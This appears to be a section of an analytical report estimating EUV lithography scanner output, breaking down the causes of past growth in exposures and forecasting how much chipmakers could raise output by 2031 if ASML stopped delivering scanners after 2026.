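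The true idle share could be higher, because a waiting scanner probably uses less power than a working one even without the controls, and short pauses may not trigger the power-saving controls. It could also be lower if the controls save some power during production. But 18% is far below the estimate of about half for the worldwide fleet in late 2022, which suggests that TSMC now has less idle time to recover than the 2022 average implies.

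*Tom's Hardware's Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap (2026)* reports that TSMC's 2026 symposium covered scheduling software and automated analysis of machine logs that reduce idle time across the factory, though TSMC gave no results for EUV. TSMC also cut the time needed to validate new machines and bring them to volume production by more than 20%. If that applies to EUV scanners, the gain is small. Getting every shipped scanner running immediately would add about 5% to 9% to worldwide output in 2026, so shortening the wait by a fifth would add 1% to 2%.

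TSMC is also converting some of its 5 nm capacity to 3 nm, which reuses 85% to 90% of the equipment. At its main site for both nodes, it now plans their production together and has made more of the machines interchangeable. A scanner that can serve either node is less likely to be idle for lack of wafers. But 3 nm wafers need more EUV exposures than 5 nm ones, so the conversion can result in more exposures but fewer finished wafers.

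### Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and Intel

No other large EUV user appears to have published output per scanner. The nearest equivalent is Intel's High-NA wafer count, which covers only a few scanners used mostly for development.

For the other chipmakers, the available information is about purchases. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Doubling EUV Fleet by 2027* (2025), which relays a Korean report, says that SK hynix had about 20 EUV scanners in September 2025, including some for research, and planned to add about 20 more by 2027. The company later disclosed an 11.9 trillion won ($7.9 billion) order, which Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix places record $8 billion order for ASML EUV lithography machines* puts at roughly 30 scanners. The Technology Express' *Samsung Lands $7.4B EUV Deal for AI Chip Fab Expansion*, a weaker source that relies on unnamed industry insiders, reports that Samsung has ordered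 nearly 20 for $7.4 billion.

These orders average about $260 million per scanner for SK hynix and $370 million for Samsung. A difference this large suggests that the deals include different models or other equipment, or that one of the counts is wrong. Spending is therefore a poor guide to the number of machines, let alone their output.

Revenue allows a rough comparison of TSMC and Intel. In its 2026 article on TSMC's expansion, Tom's Hardware estimates that EUV processes brought in less than 20% of Intel Foundry's 2025 revenue, or at most $3.6 billion. TSMC earned about $62 billion from its 3 nm and 5 nm families, over 17 times as much. The Korean report implies that Intel has around 40 scanners, since it forecast that SK hynix would match or overtake Intel at that number. TSMC had 4 to 5 times as many, so its EUV revenue per scanner was about four times Intel's or more.

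Output per scanner probably differs by less than that. TSMC can charge more for its wafers, whereas Intel's foundry revenue comes almost entirely from its own product divisions. Intel also used part of its fleet to develop processes that did not yet bring in much revenue in 2025.

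## How much of the growth came from each cause

Annual exposures grew 8.7-fold between 2019 and 2022. About 62% of that growth came from additional scanners, 30% from running scanners closer to their rated speed, and 8% from faster models. Gains from running scanners closer to their rated speed had almost stopped by 2022, so growth since then has probably come mostly from more and newer machines.

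### Why the split uses logarithms

The fleet was on average 3.85 times as large in 2022 as in 2019, and the average scanner made 2.25 times as many exposures, so total exposures were 8.7 times as high. If we divide this increase between the two factors by changing one at a time, each factor's share depends on which we change first.

If the fleet grows first, while output per scanner stays at its 2019 level, exposures rise from 6 to 23.1 million. Additional scanners then account for 17.1 million of the 46 million increase, or 37%. If output per scanner grows first, exposures rise only to 13.5 million, and additional scanners account for the remaining 38.5 million, or 84%. The two results differ by 21.4 million exposures, nearly half the increase, because those exposures required growth in both factors and are credited to whichever grows second.

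Logarithms remove this problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

*ln 8.67 = ln 3.85 + ln 2.25, or 2.16 = 1.35 + 0.81*

Additional scanners account for 1.35 of the 2.16, or 62%, and higher output per scanner for 38%. Changing the order makes no difference. (Averaging the results of the two one-at-a-time calculations gives scanners 60%, which is close.)

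These are shares of the growth rate, so they cannot be converted into numbers of wafers. Without the additional scanners, the fleet would have made 13.5 million exposures in 2022, 38.5 million fewer than it actually made. Without the gain in output per scanner, it would have made 23.1 million, or 28.9 million fewer. The two differences add up to more than the whole increase because each includes the exposures that required both the additional scanners and the higher output per scanner.

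### The split for 2019 to 2022

Output per scanner is itself the product of the average rating and the actual-to-rated ratio, so the same method can divide it further.

| Cause | 2019 | 2022 | Growth factor | Logarithm | Share of growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of scanners | 40 | 154 | 3.85 | 1.35 | 62% | 57% |
| Average rating (wafers per hour) | 115 | 136 | 1.19 | 0.17 | 8% | 6% |
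| Actual-to-rated ratio | 15% | 28% | 1.89 | 0.64 | 30% | 24% |
| Total exposures (millions) | 6 | 52 | 8.67 | 2.16 | 100% | 105% |

About 70% of the growth therefore came with new machines, which enlarged the fleet and raised its average rating. The other 30% came from the higher ratio, which means more output from a given set of machines. The higher ratio accounts for 79% of the gain in output per scanner, and faster models account for the other 21%.

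TSMC's figures support the same conclusion. Its output per scanner doubled between 2019 and 2023. If its scanners' average rating rose by 23% over that period, like that of the world's fleet, everything else raised output per scanner by a factor of about 1.6, or 70% of the gain. This is only a rough check, because TSMC rounded the increase in output per scanner to a whole-number multiple.

### New models and field upgrades

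The 8% for higher ratings comes entirely from new models, because it assumes that no chipmaker had upgraded an older scanner by 2022. Upgrades could have added to it. Slides from ASML's November 2024 investor day, reproduced by Equibles (2024), confirm that the upgrade to 137 wafers per hour is for the NXE:3400B and the upgrade to 145 is for the NXE:3400C.

If every 3400-series scanner had its upgrade package throughout 2022, the fleet's average rating was 147 instead of 136. New models still account for 8% of the growth in exposures, field upgrades account for almost 4%, and the share due to a higher actual-to-rated ratio falls from 30% to 26%. That share falls because the number of exposures is fixed, so a higher rating means that less of the growth came from running scanners closer to their limit.

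If every 3400C had the 160-wafer package that Maas and colleagues list, upgrades would account for 5% to 6% of the growth. The true figure was probably much lower, because scanners were idle so often in late 2022 that few factories needed more speed.

### Why the ratio nearly doubled

The actual-to-rated ratio covers several changes, and two of them can be estimated separately.

The first cause is availability, which averaged 64% worldwide in the last quarter of 2018, 82% a year later, 87% at the end of 2021 and 90% at the end of 2022, according to the investor-day slides. Averaging the start and end of each year gives 73% for 2019 and 88.5% for 2022, an increase of 21%. Comparing the final quarters of 2019 and 2022 gives an increase of 10%. The annual averages are better for comparing with annual exposures, but they assume that availability rose steadily during 2019. Better availability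 therefore explains between 4% and 9% of the total growth in exposures.

The second cause is that a smaller share of the fleet was waiting to start work. If each scanner took one quarter to start, the share of shipped scanners in operation rose from 84% in 2019 to 92% in 2022. If each took two quarters, it rose from 71% to 84%. Both estimates assume that ASML shipped four scanners a quarter in late 2018, as it did in early 2019. The increase accounts for 4% to 7% of the growth.

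After both corrections, the ratio still rose by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, which is 13% to 21% of total growth. This remainder includes the effects of having more wafers to expose, shorter pauses between lots, less time spent on development, and any change in dose. If average doses rose as chipmakers moved from 7 nm to 5 nm, scanner operation improved by more than this factor. Volume production also started slowly in 2019, which left plenty of room to improve.

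### The slowdown hidden by the average

Output per scanner grew by an average of 31% a year from 2019 to 2022, but the yearly factors show that growth had slowed to very little by the end of the period.

| Year | More scanners | Higher average rating | Higher actual-to-rated ratio | Growth in output per scanner | Share of total growth from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.73 | 1.05 | 1.47 | 54% | 39% |
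| 2021 | 1.54 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 35% | 33% |
| 2022 | 1.45 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 8% | 4% |

About 97% of the ratio's contribution came in 2020 and 2021. Because ASML rounds its exposure totals, the ratio's change in 2022 could be anything from a 3% fall to a 7% rise. Even a 7% rise would be far below the 27% rise in 2021.

Faster scanner models contributed about the same amount every year. They were a minor cause in 2020, when the ratio rose by almost half, but by 2022 they supplied about three quarters of the small gain per scanner. The ratio's 30% share of the growth therefore depends heavily on the starting year. It drops to 22% if the calculation starts in 2020 and to 4% if it starts in 2021.

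If the 31% average growth rate had continued after 2022, the average scanner would make about 2,730 exposures a day in 2026. That is implausibly high, because it is close to the output of the best NXE:3600D in its record week in 2022. The 2022 growth rate of 8% is a safer guide to later growth, though it covers only one year and has a wide margin of error.

### Estimates for 2022 to 2026

Only part of the calculation can be repeated for recent years, because no exposure total is available for any of them. The average number of scanners grew from 154 to about 348, a factor of 2.26. New models raised the average rating from 136 to about 164 wafers per hour, a factor of 1.20. Together, these two changes would have raised annual exposures from 52 million to about 141 million if the actual-to-rated ratio had stayed at 28% and chipmakers had bought no upgrades for older models.

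The next table shows how the shares change under different assumptions about the ratio and upgrades. All 2026 figures are estimates, and some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Assumption | Exposures in 2026 (millions) | Exposures per scanner per day | More scanners | Higher ratings | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per scanner unchanged | 117 | 925 | 100% | 23% | −23% |
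| Ratio unchanged, no upgrades | 141 | 1,110 | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Ratio unchanged, all upgrades installed | 157 | 1,240 | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| Fewer scanners waiting, better availability | 160 | 1,260 | 73% | 17% | 11% |
| High case, no upgrades | 198 | 1,560 | 61% | 14% | 25% |

In the first row, the ratio has to fall from 28% to about 23.5% to cancel out the effect of the faster machines, so its share of the growth is negative. In the second and third rows, its share is zero only because the calculation holds the ratio constant.

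The fourth row is the best single estimate because it is based on evidence of how the ratio changed. According to the investor-day slides, availability was 93.5% in the third quarter of 2024, compared with an average of 88.5% in 2022. If it has stayed at that level, the gain is about 6%. Deliveries have also become smaller relative to the fleet, so a larger share of the machines is running. That adds another 4% if scanners take one quarter to start, or 9% if they take two. Together, these changes raise the ratio from 28% to about 32%.

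This estimate leaves out field upgrades, which would increase output, and higher doses for finer patterns, which would reduce it. It also assumes that scanners in use are no busier than in 2022. If chipmakers have cut idle time since then, which the shortage gives them reason to do, the true total is closer to the high case.

Under the fourth row's assumptions, output per scanner has grown by about 8% a year since 2022, down from 31% a year from 2019 to 2022. New, faster models contributed about five percentage points of that 8%, almost as much as the 6% a year they added in the earlier period. Most of the slowdown came from slower growth in the ratio, which had grown by 24% a year before 2022.

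Field upgrades are harder to classify, but the best-documented ones hardly affect the result. ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025) records "a large number" of 3800E upgrades to 220 wafers per hour in the first half of that year. If they covered the 15 machines assumed for 2024, they explain less than 1% of the growth since 2022. The later upgrade to 230 wafers per hour, which Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* identifies as the PEP-E package, explains at most about 1%.

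Upgrades to the 3400 series and the 3600D could matter more. If every scanner had the fastest upgrade shown for its model, with the 3400C at 145 wafers per hour, the average rating in 2026 would be about 182 wafers per hour. Upgrades would then account for about 9% of the growth since 2022, assuming total exposures of 160 million. The actual share is probably much lower, since many of the 2026 upgrades came late in the year.

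### How much the shares depend on the assumptions

The next table shows the 2019–2022 split recalculated with different inputs. The rows for delayed starts use quarterly shipments and the same assumption about late 2018 as before.

| Calculation for 2019–2022 | More scanners | Higher ratings | Higher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| Scanners start one quarter after shipment | 67% | 8% | 25% |
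| Scanners start two quarters after shipment | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| NXE:3400B rated at 105 instead of 112 | 62% | 10% | 28% |
| All 3400-series scanners upgraded by 2022 | 62% | 12% | 26% |
| 4.5 million exposures by the end of 2018 | 60% | 8% | 32% |
| Estimated wafers from pre-3400 models removed | 58% | 8% | 34% |
| Full range from ASML's rounding | 57–68% | 7–9% | 23–36% |

Among the alternative inputs, the installation delay has the largest effect. The number of running scanners grew faster than the number shipped, so excluding machines still being installed attributes more of the growth to the number of scanners and less to output per scanner. The sixth row uses the older total from Tom's Hardware, which makes 2019 look weaker.

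The increase in the number of scanners is the largest cause in every row. The ratio is second, accounting for at least twice as much of the growth as higher ratings. Higher ratings overtake the ratio only under several unfavourable assumptions at once. With a two-quarter delay, upgrades on every 3400-series machine, and 7 million exposures in 2019 (the top of the rounding range), higher ratings account for 13% of the growth and the ratio for 11%.

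For 2022 to 2026, errors in the scanner count are small. The *Financial performance* section of ASML's 2025 annual report lists 42 ordinary and two High-NA EUV systems for 2024, and 44 ordinary and four High-NA systems for 2025. Leaving out the six High-NA machines lowers the average fleet in 2026 from 348 to 342 and the scanners' share of growth by one or two percentage points.

The figure for 2023 could cause a similar error in the other direction. heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025) reports that ASML sold nine fewer EUV systems in 2024 than in 2023, which implies a 2023 figure of 53, the number of systems for which ASML recognized revenue. Using that figure instead of the 42 systems shipped would count 11 machines twice and add two or three percentage points to the scanners' share.

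The split between models is less certain, but it has little effect on the results. In July 2024, ASML (2024) expected 3800Es to make up most shipments in the second half of that year, which fits the 15 assumed here but also 20 or more. For 2025, it said most of the ordinary EUV scanners it sold were 3800Es. Changing 20 machines from the 3600D to the 3800E raises the 2026 average by about three wafers per hour and attributes roughly two more points of growth to higher ratings.

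Delayed starts matter more. With total exposures of 160 million, the scanners' share rises from 73% to 78% if machines start one quarter after shipment and to 82% if they start two quarters after. Even in the high case, where output per scanner grew fastest, the share is 61% without a delay and 69% with a two-quarter delay. More scanners therefore account for most of the growth since 2022 across the whole range. The ratio's contribution could be negative or as much as a quarter of the growth, and only a newer count of exposures from ASML would narrow that down.

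## How fast output could grow with no new deliveries

If ASML delivered no more EUV scanners after the end of 2026, chipmakers could probably still raise total exposures by about half over the next five years. That is 8% a year, within a range of about 5% to 15%. In the central estimate, more than half of the gain comes from keeping scanners supplied with wafers, and growth slows from 13% in the first year to 4% in the fifth. These are this report's own estimates, because ASML has published no such forecast.

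### What the forecast assumes

The forecast runs to 2031 and assumes that deliveries of EUV scanners stop on 31 December 2026. ASML continues to service its scanners and sell parts and upgrades, and chipmakers can still buy all other equipment, including DUV scanners. The forecast also assumes that demand stays high enough to use every extra exposure. This is fairly safe at first, because chipmakers expect their supply to fall short of demand until at least 2028, according to Fouquet in Roic AI's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

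Under the model split used earlier, the fleet at the end of 2026 has 380 scanners: 44 NXE:3400B, 62 3400C, 172 3600D and 102 3800E. Their average rating is 168 wafers per hour before upgrades to older models. The starting point is what all 380 would produce in a year at the 2026 fleet's productivity.

"Total room" means output in 2031 divided by that starting point. The yearly growth rate is the fifth root of the total room, minus one:

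| Total room over five years | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 4.6% |
| 1.5 times | 8.4% |
| 2 times | 14.9% |

### Why past growth per scanner is a poor guide

If output per scanner kept growing by 31% a year, as it did from 2019 to 2022, the average scanner would make about 5,800 exposures a day by 2031. That is more than the 5,520 a 3800E would make running nonstop at its rated 230 wafers per hour.

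Output per scanner has grown an estimated 8% a year since 2022, but about five percentage points of that came from new models, which raise the average only while ASML keeps delivering them. The rest came from better availability and from a smaller share of the fleet waiting to start work. Availability was already 93.5% in 2024, so raising it to 100% would add only another 7% to output in total.

Chipmakers made the large operating gains of 2020 and 2021 while learning to use EUV in volume production, and they cannot repeat that initial learning on the same machines.

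### Scanners delivered but not yet running

Output would rise in 2027 even without improvements, because many of the scanners delivered in 2026 ran for only part of that year. If scanners start one quarter after shipment, about 16 are not yet running at the end of 2026, or about 33 if they take two quarters. These machines are faster than average, so starting them adds 6% to 12% to the capacity in operation.

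The effect on calendar-year totals is larger, because scanners that started partway through 2026 also run for a full year for the first time. With a one-quarter delay, 380 scanners running all year at 2026 productivity produce 19% more than the fleet did in 2026, and with a two-quarter delay they produce 26% more.

The whole gain arrives by about mid-2027 and cannot recur. The forecast's growth rates exclude it. Comparing reported totals for 2026 and 2027 without removing it would make the fleet seem to be improving much faster than it was.

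### Room for field upgrades

The next table applies the fastest known upgrade for each model to the machines in the fleet. The figure of 185 wafers per hour for the 3600D has the weakest support, because it comes from ASML's factory demonstration.

| Model | Scanners | Rating before upgrade | Rating after upgrade | Added to fleet capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 44 | 112 | 137 | 1.7% |
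| NXE:3400C | 62 | 135 | 160 | 2.4% |
| NXE:3600D | 172 | 160 | 185 | 6.7% |
| NXE:3800E delivered before 2026 | 57 | 220 | 230 | 0.9% |
| All known upgrades | 335 | – | – | 11.8% |

More than half of the room for growth is in the 3600D. At production doses, upgrading it may raise output by more than the rated gain. The demonstration used a better collector mirror, which shortens only exposure time, and exposure takes up more of each pass at higher doses. If a 3600D spends 10 seconds per wafer on handling and movement, the same mirror raises its output by about 20% at 50 mJ/cm², compared with 16% at 30 mJ/cm².

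Chipmakers have already used some of this room, since upgrade sales rose sharply during 2026. The low case assumes half of the 11.8% remains, giving a gain of 6%. The central case assumes two thirds remains and adds 3% for upgrades that do not exist yet, for a total of 11%.

There is good evidence that new upgrades are coming. In Statementdog's transcript of the July call, Fouquet says that customers want ASML to speed up the work and that it plans new upgrade products for 2027 and even 2028. Neither he nor Dassen has said how fast the upgraded scanners would be. Making every 3800E about 20 wafers per hour faster would add 3% to fleet capacity.

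### Can older scanners get the 3800F's speed?

ASML plans to introduce the NXE:3800F, rated at 260 wafers per hour, in 2027. It has not said whether a 3800E can be upgraded to match.

The 3800E and 3800F are closely related. Tom's Hardware lists the same target for both, at most 0.9 nm, for overlay, which is how accurately a scanner aligns one layer with the layers printed before it. Fouquet said in July that a chipmaker could mix the two models at the 2 nm node. On the same call, Mehdi Hosseini, an analyst at Susquehanna, described their base systems as very similar and asked how customers would choose between upgrading a 3800E and buying a 3800F. Fouquet answered that customers wanted both, but he did not say that an upgraded 3800E would run at 260.

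A partial upgrade seems more likely than none, since ASML has already raised the 3800E from 195 wafers per hour to 220 and then 230. Bringing all 102 machines up to 260 would add 4.8% to the fleet's capacity. Only the high case includes this gain. It also assumes that all the known upgrades are still to come and that other new packages add 3%, for a total of 20%.

The older models are much poorer candidates for reaching 260 wafers per hour, which allows 13.8 seconds per wafer. If a 3600D needs 10 seconds for handling and movement, it has 3.8 seconds left to deliver light that now takes about 12.5 seconds. It would have to deliver light more than three times as fast, or have new mechanics.

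### The 1,000-watt light source

ASML's 1,000-watt source is a larger step, but it will probably come too late to matter before 2031. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (Van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML raised the rate of tin droplets from 60,000 to 100,000 per second and used stronger laser pulses. An additional pulse shapes each droplet before the main one hits it. Heise's *EUV Lithography* gives the earlier rate as 50,000, the figure for older scanners.

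The sources disagree about dates, partly because a working light source and a scanner that can use it are different milestones:

| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | 1,000-watt systems, over 330 wafers per hour | before 2030 |
| Heise | ready for mass production, 330 wafers per hour | by 2030 |
| MarketBeat | scanners running at 330 wafers per hour | 2031 |
| Tom's Hardware | NXE:4200G, at least 300 wafers per hour | 2030–2031 |
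| Tom's Hardware | NXE:4200H, at least 330 wafers per hour | 2032–2033 |

The evidence on retrofits is mixed. According to TechSpot, Michael Purvis, who leads the technology for ASML's EUV light source, told Reuters that the advance is compatible with the company's existing hardware architecture. But ASML could not confirm to Heise that installed scanners could be upgraded. The rest of the scanner has to withstand the higher power, and the stage that carries the mask has to move faster. Both of ASML's statements can be true if the new source fits an old scanner that cannot make full use of it.

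A rough calculation suggests that a 1,000-watt source alone would not bring a 3800E to 330 wafers per hour. At its rated 230 wafers per hour, the scanner takes 15.7 seconds per wafer. Handling and movement are assumed to take 7 of those seconds, based on the 3400C's 10 seconds and the 3800E's faster stages, which leaves 8.7 for exposure with a 600-watt source. Raising the power to 1,000 watts would cut exposure to 5.2 seconds and the total to 12.2, or about 295 wafers per hour. To reach 330, handling and movement would also have to be more than a second faster.

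If ASML offers a retrofit, it will probably be for the 3800E and the High-NA models. TrendForce, citing Wccftech, expects ASML to focus on these because older models have thermal limits. ASML's platform plans also cast doubt on whether installed machines will get the full 330 wafers per hour. Van Gerven (2024), in *ASML Investor Day takeaways*, reports that ASML will move to a single EUV platform with interchangeable optics from about 2030. If the 4200 models belong to that platform, their speed will depend on more than the light source.

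Raising every 3800E from 230 to 330 wafers per hour would add 16% to the capacity of the end-2026 fleet. Even if a retrofit went on sale in 2030, only part of that gain would reach factories in time to affect output in 2031, so all three cases leave it out.

### Higher availability

Availability has little room left to rise. The central case assumes it goes from 93.5% to 95%, the level DUV scanners reach, which would add just under 2% to output. The high case assumes 96%, which would add 3%, and the low case assumes no gain because the machines are getting older.

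High-NA scanners have more room to improve. Van Gerven reports that they were at 84% in July 2026, with a long-term goal of 93%. But there are only about a dozen, so reaching that goal would add less than half a percent to the whole fleet's output.

### Keeping scanners supplied with wafers

Utilisation could rise more than any other factor, but the data on it are the weakest. The estimate of 160 million exposures for 2026 is about 34% of what the running scanners could make at their rated speed, assuming machines start one quarter after shipment. With 93.5% availability and an average dose of 50 mJ/cm², that would mean they were exposing wafers for about 50% of their available time. But the 160 million estimate assumes that scanners are no busier than in 2022. If they are busier, utilisation is already higher and has less room to rise.

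The three cases therefore start from different levels and rise to the same one, 70%:

- **High growth:** utilisation starts at 50%, which leaves room for 40% more output.
- **Central:** it starts at 55%, which leaves 27%. Exposures in 2026 are then about 176 million.
- **Low growth:** it starts at 60%, which leaves 17%. Exposures in 2026 are about 192 million.

The 70% limit is a judgement. TSMC's trial of power-saving controls suggests that scanners in one of its factories were busy about 82% of the time. The worldwide average should be lower, since it includes research machines and small fleets that cannot share work as easily. Every factory also loses time between lots. Chipmakers can shorten the scanners' waits by keeping more wafers ready at each one, but then every wafer takes longer to get through the factory.

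Reaching 70% also requires investment in other equipment. If a scanner is idle because etching or deposition is too slow, the factory needs more etching or deposition machines and space for them. Tammy Qiu, an analyst at Berenberg, described 2026 on the July call as a year of clean-room shortages, with more space due in 2027 and 2028. That space would help even if no scanners arrived, because it could hold the other equipment.

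A chipmaker could also move research scanners into production. This would raise output quickly but probably cause its next node to fall behind.

### Lower doses and better pellicles

On a 3400C, cutting the dose from 50 to 45 mJ/cm² saves 2.75 seconds per wafer and raises output by 8%. A factory has to requalify a layer before it changes the resist or the dose, and it also has to keep defects down.

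Better pellicles may be an easier gain. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's current composite pellicle lets through just over 90% of the light, while carbon nanotube pellicles let through up to 97%. Light passes through the pellicle twice, so nanotubes would deliver up to 16% more of it. With that gain, a 3400C working at 50 mJ/cm² would run about 12% faster. Mitsui Chemicals is building capacity for 5,000 nanotube pellicles a year and aims to sell them commercially in 2026.

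Only layers printed with a pellicle would benefit from more transparent films, and some chipmakers may already have films that transmit more than 90%. In the central case, the gain is 5%, roughly what nanotube films would add if a little under half of all exposures used them. In the high case, it is 15%, which also requires cutting the dose to 45 mJ/cm². In the low case, the higher doses needed for finer patterns cancel out the gains from better resists and films.

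### The three cases

The gains from the four sources multiply.

| Source of growth | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field upgrades | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Availability | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Utilisation | 1.17 | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| Dose, resist and pellicles | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Total room | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.99 |
| Rounded | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Growth per year | 4.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

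On a logarithmic scale, higher utilisation accounts for 58% of the growth in the central case and field upgrades for 25%. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting level of utilisation, which nobody has published. If scanners already expose wafers for 70% of their available time, growth in the central case falls to a factor of 1.19, or 3.5% a year, which is below the low case.

The three cases differ more in growth than in final output, because those with more room to grow start lower. With all 380 scanners running, annual exposures rise by 2031 from about 228 million to 285 million in the low case, from about 209 million to 314 million in the central case, and from about 190 million to 380 million in the high case.

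In the central case, the average scanner makes about 2,260 exposures a day in 2031, or 51% of its upgraded rating. The high case requires about 2,740 a day, nearly as many as the best 3600D made in its record week in 2022. The machines would be faster by then, so this is 57% of their rating, compared with 76% for the record. The high case is physically possible, but every source of growth has to go well at once, so it is closer to a ceiling than to an equally likely alternative.

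### Growth year by year

Output would grow unevenly rather than by 8.4% every year. Chipmakers can install software upgrades quickly and will start with the scanners that limit production most. New upgrade packages arrive in 2027 and 2028. Changes to resists take longer, and each further cut in idle time is harder than the last.

The path below assumes that 30% of the total growth, measured in logarithms, comes in the first year, followed by 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% in the next four years. These shares are also a judgement. The exposure figures are for a fleet of 380 scanners, all running.

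| Year | Low | Central | High | Central case, exposures (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 209 |
| 2027 | 7% | 13% | 23% | 236 |
| 2028 | 6% | 11% | 19% | 261 |
| 2029 | 5% | 8% | 15% | 283 |
| 2030 | 3% | 6% | 11% | 301 |
| 2031 | 2% | 4% | 7% | 314 |

Reported totals would rise much more at first. In the central case, exposures increase 33%, from 176 million in 2026 to about 234 million in 2027. More than half of that increase comes from scanners delivered in 2026 working a fuller year. Growth then drops to about 11% in 2028. The 2027 total is slightly below the table's 236 million because the last machines start during the first quarter.

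### Comparison with the record to 2022

The slowdown in 2022 supports the low case better than the central one. Output per scanner rose 8% that year, but faster models accounted for about six points of that, leaving 2% for everything else. If everything else kept adding 2% a year for five years, output per scanner would rise 10%. Upgrades at the central rate would bring the total increase to 23%, or about 4% a year.

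The central case requires chipmakers to do better than they did in 2022, and they now have more reason to. Demand for memory chips was already falling in late 2022, so some scanners probably had too few wafers to keep them busy. In 2026 chipmakers have too few scanners for the wafers they want to process. Dassen said in July that ASML's customers would take "whatever they can do to increase productivity". If deliveries stopped completely, each extra exposure would be even more valuable.

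This argument is about incentives, and no exposure count is available to test it. Growth of 4% to 5% a year requires nothing unusual, but 8% would require companies across the industry to cut idle time substantially, including those that have so far got much less out of their scanners than TSMC.

### Comparison with planned deliveries

Planned deliveries would raise capacity far more quickly. The roughly 85 ordinary scanners planned for 2027, averaging about 232 wafers per hour, would add 31% to the fleet's rated capacity. ASML is studying an increase to about 110 scanners in 2028. If a third of those are 3800Fs, they would add another 32%.

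Two years of these deliveries would therefore raise the fleet's capacity 72% above its level at the end of 2026. Without them, output in the central case rises by 25% over the same two years. Most of that 25% would also be available with deliveries, so if deliveries stopped, the industry would lose nearly all of the 72% increase.

The 50% gain in output that the central case reaches by 2031 equals the rated capacity of about 137 new 3800Es, or roughly 19 months of deliveries at the 2027 rate. The 13% gained in 2027 equals the capacity of about 35 new 3800Es.

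ASML expects even these deliveries to fall short of demand. According to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), the company began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, but Dassen said in July that the campus would help only after 2028.

### What would lower the forecast

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the central case.

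| Change | Total room | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average dose rises from 50 to 60 mJ/cm² | 1.32 | 5.7% |
| Availability falls to 85% | 1.35 | 6.2% |
| All NXE:3400Bs leave the fleet | 1.39 | 6.8% |
| Each finished wafer needs 25% more exposures | 1.21 (finished wafers) | 3.9% |

Rising doses are a serious risk because they would affect every scanner. On a 3400C, raising the dose from 50 to 60 mJ/cm² lowers output by 13%, which is more than all the upgrades in the central case add.

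**More layers per wafer** would not change how many exposures the scanners make, but each wafer would need more of them, so fewer chips would be made. Fouquet said in July that the newest DRAM generations, 1b and 1c, already use more EUV layers than earlier ones. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC will print its A16 and A14 logic nodes with ordinary EUV scanners and split some layers over several exposures. High-NA scanners could partly reverse this by replacing several exposures with one, but a stop in deliveries that included them would prevent that.

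**Ageing** matters most for the 3400 series, which supplies about a fifth of the fleet's capacity. The oldest will be 14 years old in 2031. ASML has a good record of keeping old machines in use, but EUV scanners are more complicated than earlier types, and none has worked in volume production for 14 years.

**Other equipment** could limit output before the EUV scanners do. If the layer count stays the same, a factory that makes 50% more EUV exposures also needs 50% more etching, deposition and DUV exposure. It would be a problem if deliveries of DUV scanners stopped too, because chipmakers print most layers on them. *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* gives a target of 330 wafers per hour for the main immersion DUV models that ASML will ship in 2027, but factories would get that speed only from new machines.

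### If upgrades stop as well

A ban on deliveries might also cover upgrades. There is a precedent in DUV, although ASML has never sold an EUV scanner to China. According to Tom's Hardware, export rules prevent ASML from raising the throughput of installed systems in China by more than 1%. Under a similar rule for EUV scanners, chipmakers would still have the gains that they can make themselves:

| | Low | Central | High |
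|---|---|---|---|
| Total room with upgrades | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.99 |
| Total room without upgrades | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| Growth per year without upgrades | 3.2% | 6.3% | 10.6% |

Growth in the central case would be about two percentage points a year lower. The reduction would be largest in the first two years, when software upgrades would otherwise have added capacity almost immediately. These figures assume that chipmakers can still get new pellicles and resists, which come largely from other companies.

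Losing service and spare parts would be far worse. A collector mirror with the lifetime reported in 2019 would last around six weeks on a scanner that exposes wafers 55% of the time. Newer mirrors may last longer, but scanners would slow down and then stop once the spares ran out. In the central case, a fall in availability to 63%, about the fleet's level in late 2018, would cancel the entire five-year gain.
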